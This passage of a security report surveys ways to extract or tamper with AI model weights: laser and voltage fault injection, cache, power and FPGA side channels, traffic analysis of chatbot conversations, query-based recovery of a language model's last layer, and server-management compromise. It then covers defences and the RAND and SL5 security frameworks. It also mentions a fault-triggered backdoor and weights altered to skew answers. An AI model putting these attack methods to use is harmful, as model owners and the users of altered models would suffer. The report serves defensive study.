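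Those figures come from simulation. In a physical test, the team opened the package of an ARM Cortex-M3, fired a laser at it and recovered 90 per cent of the most significant bits of a small digit classifier from 15 inputs. This took three hours, with a signal from the chip to time each pulse. Each bit requires one run per input, and each run took 150 milliseconds, so three hours covers 4,800 bits, or just 600 weights. For a network with a million weights, testing only the most significant bit of each with 1,500 inputs would take

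1,000,000 × 1,500 × 0.15 seconds = 225,000,000 seconds,

or about seven years, even if the larger network ran as fast as the small one.

The attacker must also know the architecture, see the model's scores and have a second device on which to map the flash memory. An earlier proposal, *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020), recovers exact values by flipping the signs of numbers during the computation. According to Hector and colleagues, it applies only to the last layer and the evidence for it comes from simulations. The attack could still be useful against a public model whose owner has retrained only that layer.

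Most fault attacks on neural networks are meant to change a model's answers rather than copy the model. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to activate a backdoor that an attacker had already planted in the model. Of the 17 earlier physical attacks they list, only two were meant to extract a model.

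### Defences against glitching

A voltage sensor on the die can reset the chip when the supply voltage drops too far. A clock sensor can do the same when a clock tick comes too early, which causes similar errors. These sensors have to react within nanoseconds, but they can't be too sensitive, because the supply in a car is never perfectly steady and a false alarm would restart the computer. Keysight found it surprising that Tesla's chip had no protection against faults.

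Software can repeat an important check, so the attacker must cause several errors in one start-up. It can also wait for a random time before each check, so the attacker does not know when to cause the error. The table estimates the effect of both measures, starting from the success rate on HW4 of one in 206 attempts. The estimates assume that each check is equally hard to skip, that the errors are independent, and that the attacker still makes 33 attempts a second.

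| Checks to skip | Average time, no random delay | Average time, 100 possible moments for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 3 | 3 days | 8,300 years |

The two measures give strong protection together but little alone. Real chips will do worse than the table shows if one long voltage drop can spoil two checks, or if the attacker can tell from the chip's power use when a check is about to begin. A limit on failed starts would also help, though few carmakers would want a computer that disables itself after a series of power faults. Even a chip designed with security in mind can fail, as the RP2350 did in Raspberry Pi's contest.

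Hector and colleagues propose defending against the safe-error attack by randomly scaling some of the network's internal values by a factor between 0.9 and 1 on each run. The scores then vary even without a fault, so the attacker can't tell whether a fault changed them. The scaling reduced accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker can average out the variation, but would need to run each input at least 1,000 times and inject a fault each time.

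### Flaws that an update cannot fix

A manufacturer can fix most software with an update, but the first start-up code is part of the silicon, like the weights in the HC1, and runs before the device loads any update. Improving later programs does not help, because an attacker who defeats the first check can replace them. The manufacturer has to produce a new version of the chip, and devices already sold remain vulnerable. The manufacturer can still encrypt each new model with a new key and stop sending models to computers it knows to be compromised.

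A fault attack on the chip used in older Autopilot computers led to an easier attack. Autopilot 2 and 2.5 used NVIDIA's Tegra X2, which is also in the Magic Leap One headset. Chaos Computer Club's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (2025) describes how a researcher used fault injection to read out the chip's permanent start-up code. The researcher then found a flaw in the code's USB recovery mode that, according to the Chaos Computer Club, affects every Tegra X2 and cannot be patched. An attacker can exploit this flaw over a USB connection without disturbing the device's power supply.

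## Remote side channels compared with physical ones

Even the flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X2 can be exploited only by someone who plugs in a USB cable. A remote attacker only needs to run software on the machine, send it queries or watch its network traffic. Most remote side channels published so far reveal how a model is built or used, but very few have revealed any of its weights.

### Timing on shared hardware

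Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on one processor. The programs can't read each other's memory, but they share caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. If a program gets an item quickly, it can tell that the item was already in a shared cache because another program had used it. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attack called Cache Telepathy used cache timing to recover a model's architecture and hyperparameters. It did not recover the weights, because a matrix-multiplication library follows the same steps whatever numbers it multiplies.

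GATEBLEED uses a different shared component, the matrix-multiplication unit (AMX) in each core of Intel's recent Xeon server processors. To save power, the processor switches this unit off in stages when no program is using it. One multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles at successive stages of shutdown. The longest delay is about 7 microseconds at 3 gigahertz, long enough for any program to measure.

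The attacker's program must run on the same core as the model. It avoids using AMX until the unit switches off, lets the model run, then times a single AMX multiplication. The multiplication runs faster if the model has just used AMX.

AMX activity reveals private information if the amount of work a model does depends on its input. An early-exit network, for example, stops once its confidence in an answer is high enough, and confidence tends to be higher for examples the network was trained on. Kalyanapu's team used AMX activity to infer whether an input had been in the training data, with 81 per cent accuracy for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and 99.72 per cent for an image classifier with early exits. The team also identified, without error, which specialised part of a "mixture-of-experts" model had handled an input.

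The attack recovered no weights. The delay depends on when AMX last ran, and changing the numbers being multiplied did not affect it. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention another attack, Thor, in which the numbers did affect the delay when the unit was in its deepest sleep state, but Thor revealed only how many of them were zero.

They also argue that someone could exploit AMX over a network by timing a model's responses. For the transformer, processing times for inputs from the training data and for other inputs differed by about 500,000 cycles, or a sixth of a millisecond at 3 gigahertz. Internet delays often vary by more than that, so an attacker would probably have to average response times over many queries.

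In another experiment, the team used the AMX delay to carry data out of a server over a network. This relied on Spectre, a flaw that makes a processor briefly handle data it should not touch, and on the presence of suitable code in the server's own software. The channel leaked 0.067 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes

256 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 3,800 seconds,

or about 64 minutes, while 70 GB of weights would take about 265,000 years.

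*DeepSteal* (2022) remotely recovered some bits of the weights themselves from image classifiers. It used Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the data stored next to it, so a program on the same machine can infer some bits of another program's data. The team then trained copies of the classifiers to fill in the rest of the weights, much as Hector's team did with its laser. The copies were more than 90 per cent accurate on small colour photographs.

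### Power readings without a probe

Many processors measure their own energy use to help software manage heat and battery life. In 2020 Moritz Lipp and colleagues showed in *PLATYPUS* that an ordinary user's program could read Intel's energy counters and recover cryptographic keys from them.

The counters update roughly once a millisecond. A 3-gigahertz processor goes through 3 million cycles in that time, so each reading adds up the energy of many instructions. To overcome this, Lipp's team made the processor repeat the same operation on the same secret until it dominated the reading, then averaged the results. An attacker who controlled the operating system recovered an RSA key in about 100 minutes by holding a protected program at a single instruction. Without that control, recovering an AES key took between 26 and 277 hours.

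PLATYPUS did not attack a neural network, and the slow counters would make that difficult. AMX can perform 1,024 multiplications per cycle, so one reading could cover

1,024 × 3,000,000 ≈ 3 billion multiplications,

most of them with different weights. An attacker could learn when a model was running, and perhaps tell long layers apart, but could not isolate a weight without making the processor repeat one multiplication.

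Sensors built into a rented FPGA are much faster. If two customers share the chip, one can configure some of its logic cells as a voltage sensor. At each clock tick, the sensor sends a signal down a chain of gates and records how far it gets before the next tick. When the other customer's circuit draws more current, the supply voltage dips, the gates slow down and the signal travels less far. The sensor can take 100 million readings a second or more, enough to follow individual steps of an accelerator.

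In 2021 Shayan Moini and colleagues used such a sensor to recover the handwritten digits that a binarized network was classifying. The recovered images had a correlation of up to 79 per cent with the originals on the team's own boards, and 72 per cent on FPGAs rented from Amazon. The experiment recovered only inputs, not weights, although at this speed the same sensor could supply traces for correlation analysis. The main obstacle is getting access to the victim's chip. Amazon rented each chip to one customer at a time, so the team had to act as both attacker and victim.

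Some operators expose their power readings to the internet by mistake. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes more than 2,000 servers whose monitoring data anyone online could read without logging in. The data covered the power use, memory use and activity of over 12,000 GPUs, including H100s and B300s. Operators usually collect such readings seconds apart, which is too slow to show a neural network's layers but fast enough to follow a long training run, as a slow meter on a building's power supply can.

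### The topic of an encrypted conversation

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it generates them. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection can still see each packet's size and timing. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise a conversation's topic from this data.

The researchers tested 28 language models, using questions about the legality of money laundering as the target topic. For many of the models, the classifiers separated these questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly. A real eavesdropper would face a harder task because very few conversations concern any one topic, so the researchers estimated the results for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every target. For many models, the classifier could still find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without a false alarm.

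The attacker only needs to see the traffic, which an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to do. The attacker cannot learn individual weights from the packets. The AI provider can add random padding, send several tokens at a time or insert dummy packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

### Querying the model

A customer can also learn about a model from its answers. This is not a side channel, because the attacker uses the output the service is meant to provide.

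In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. This layer takes a list of *d* internal numbers, **h**, and calculates a score for each of the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary:

**z** = *W***h**,

where *W* is a table of weights with *V* rows and *d* columns. A model may have 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers, so the scores can't vary independently.

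For example, a tiny model with three tokens might return the scores (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7) to three queries. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so only two numbers vary freely and *d* is 2. With a real model, the attacker collects more than *d* sets of scores, counts how many are independent, and calculates *W* from them. However, the attacker cannot distinguish *W* and **h** from a mixed version of *W* with the opposite mixing applied to **h**, because the products are identical.

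For under $20, Carlini's team recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, apart from this mixing. Ada's layer has about 50,000 rows and 1,024 columns, or roughly 51 million weights, thousands of times as many as Horvath's team recovered from a GPU with a probe. Carlini's team estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

The method reaches only the last layer, which in a model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 and an internal width of 8,192 contains about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 per cent of the total. OpenAI and Google also changed their services after learning of the attack. Among experts interviewed by the US research organisation RAND (2024), opinions on extracting a whole model through queries ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. An attacker can instead train a new model to imitate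 the original's answers, which copies some of the original's abilities but not its weights.

### Breaking into the server

An intruder who gains control of the right computer can read the weights directly. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated one way to do this on an NVIDIA platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The demonstration used hardware that helps run the server. Such hardware includes data processing units (DPUs), which are separate chips that handle tasks such as networking, and baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which are small computers that let staff manage a server remotely.

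An attacker generally needs to reach one of these devices over a network, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. Eclypsium altered a model's weights in under a minute. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another compromised model told a user with chest pain to stay at home.

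CNN reported tampering and did not say that Eclypsium had copied a model. But the same access would allow an attacker to steal one, and sending 70 GB over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes only a little over nine minutes.

NVIDIA said the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed it for CNN found it credible, though one said it was fundamentally the same as earlier attacks in which a device reads memory directly. The access it requires is realistic. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits.

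| Attack | Foothold | What it revealed | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy | Code on the same processor | Architecture | None |
| GATEBLEED | Code on the same core | Training data, choice of expert | None |
| DeepSteal | Code on the same machine | Some bits of the weights | Partial |
| PLATYPUS | A user account on the machine | Cryptographic keys | None |
| Moini and colleagues | Part of the same FPGA | Input images | None |
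| Whisper Leak | A view of the network | Topic of a conversation | None |
| Carlini and colleagues | A customer account | Internal width, last layer | Last layer, apart from mixing |
| Eclypsium | Access to a DPU or BMC | Contents of memory | None reported, but readable |

### What a probe can do that software cannot

An attacker with physical access can choose where to place a probe and how fast to sample. A remote attacker is limited to the signals the machine exposes, such as a total over one millisecond or the time since a unit last ran. Among remote methods, FPGA sensors come closest to the quality of a physical measurement, but they require the attacker to share the chip.

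The other attacks that need code running beside the victim also depend on shared hardware. A company that serves a large model usually fills whole servers with it, so no outsider's program runs on the same core. Physical measurement still works on a dedicated machine, as do Whisper Leak and Carlini's method, which use only the connection between the service and its customers.

Remote attacks are much easier to repeat on a large scale than physical ones. The same program can run on thousands of servers, and an internet provider could apply one classifier to millions of conversations, while a probe measures one chip at a time. Scale is a great advantage for stealing users' data or individual keys, but it matters much less for stealing weights, which a thief needs to copy only once.

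The risk of being caught depends more on who owns the machine than on the method. Nobody is watching a buyer who measures a device at home. RAND considers physical attacks in a data centre riskier than remote ones, since the intruder is more likely to be caught and the penalties are often heavier. It adds that a capable group can anonymously hire local criminals. Remote attackers can operate from another country, and those who only watch network traffic leave no trace. Querying a model leaves records with the provider, and running code on a server may trigger an alarm, although GATEBLEED evaded the attack detectors that Kalyanapu's team tested.

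Operators can close or narrow most remote channels without replacing hardware. After PLATYPUS, Linux stopped ordinary users from reading the energy counters, and Intel changed the counters' output. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 against the most serious forms of GATEBLEED. Switching AMX off whenever the core changes programs would give more protection but increase power use by 2 to 12 per cent.

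Such fixes often block one way of observing an effect and leave its cause in place. In the Hertzbleed attack, for example, differences in power use changed the processor's clock speed, so an attacker could infer those differences from timing without reading any counter. Physical channels are even harder to close, because a software update can add masking or shuffling but can't stop a chip's current from varying with its data.

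### Who can meet the physical requirements

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report based on those interviews, sorts attackers into five levels, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to resist each. The table lists the attackers' approximate resources and some of the measures for physical access and side channels. Each security level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

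| Attackers | Resources | Security level | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Ordinary cloud data centres |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Guards and a log of visitors |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Regular searches for intruders and unauthorised devices |
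| OC4, standard state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Confidential computing, protection against simple radiation attacks |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | Supervised access for everyone, added noise and delays |

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights and, with its experts, estimates how likely each type of attacker is to succeed. Scores run from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) in steps of 20 percentage points. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker obtain the weights, for instance by yielding a key.

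| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating a device's physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Extracting the model through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to a system | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

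Side channels score low partly because the weights are so large. RAND says that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full model this way, but that an attacker can still use a side channel to steal a key that decrypts the weights. Its experts disagreed particularly strongly about these attacks. The scores are also for attacks on an average technology company, so they don't apply to someone who already owns the device.

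A buyer of an edge device meets almost every requirement for a physical attack. The buyer can take months, choose the inputs, repeat a run millions of times and buy more units for practice. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that running a model on the device reduces its exposure to network attacks but also gives every customer a device that contains the weights. Nearly all the successful physical attacks on neural networks used hardware that anyone can buy.

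Expertise is the main thing a buyer may lack, and AI can now supply some of it. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher called Kate used GPT-6 Astra to design a glitching board for an NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card. The card contains the same die as the A100, a data-centre accelerator. She disturbed the card's power at start-up, which let her write to fuses that NVIDIA had locked and re-enable memory it had switched off. The card held no model to recover, but she showed that one person can glitch a data-centre die without a laboratory's backing.

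An insider at a data centre can reach machines that hold far more valuable models, but usually has minutes or hours beside them instead of months. That is enough time to attach a memory tap or leave a small receiver nearby, but not to polish a die or record millions of traces with a hand-placed probe. Insiders also have simpler options, such as copying files they are allowed to use. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Neither leak required a side channel. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer.

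The company operating the data centre is in a stronger position than any one employee because it controls the building, the cameras and the operating system. TEE.fail shows what such an operator could do with a memory tap.

**A thief on the supply route** gets the hardware but often not the model. A new server has not yet received any weights, and a used one loses the contents of its working memory when it is unplugged. The thief may find only an encrypted disk, or keys in fuses that take destructive work to read. Hardwired chips like the HC1 are the exception. With other machines, an attacker may gain more by fitting a tap and letting the delivery continue. Thieves can also get data from discarded equipment, because companies sometimes fail to wipe old drives. Some break into working data centres. RAND describes a raid on a data centre in Chicago in which attackers incapacitated a guard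 and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years.

A state can combine all these positions by intercepting a delivery, recruiting an employee and sending what it obtains to its own laboratory. It can also afford the most expensive methods. Imaging a hardwired frontier model would cost an estimated $13 million to $26 million, which is more than the budget RAND assumes for an OC4 operation but a small part of the $1 billion it assumes for OC5. A government can also use force on its own territory. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Even so, RAND's scores suggest that a state would usually try to exploit software flaws and target people first.

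### Standards for the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for running finished models and says companies could build it with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would not suit most commercial services, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

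*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques behind a model and lists 44 routes for stealing them. Some of these techniques can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Many architectures can be too, so a rival may find it easier to question an engineer than to measure a GPU's emissions with an antenna.

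*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed successor. It is meant to help AI companies become able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Companies would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, inside buildings that follow US rules for rooms holding classified information. They would shield the racks against radiation, condition the power supply to stop leaks through the cables, and let nobody enter the most sensitive areas alone.

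The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to send, which would give staff time to notice an intruder like the one in Eclypsium's demonstration. The limit would have no effect on someone who carried a machine away or took measurements from it on site.

For those cases the draft requires accelerators that encrypt the links between chips and protect the processor and its memory from tampering. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products, including NVIDIA's Blackwell, do not meet this requirement. New hardware protections take years to develop, so the draft tells AI companies to press chipmakers for them while the designs can still change.
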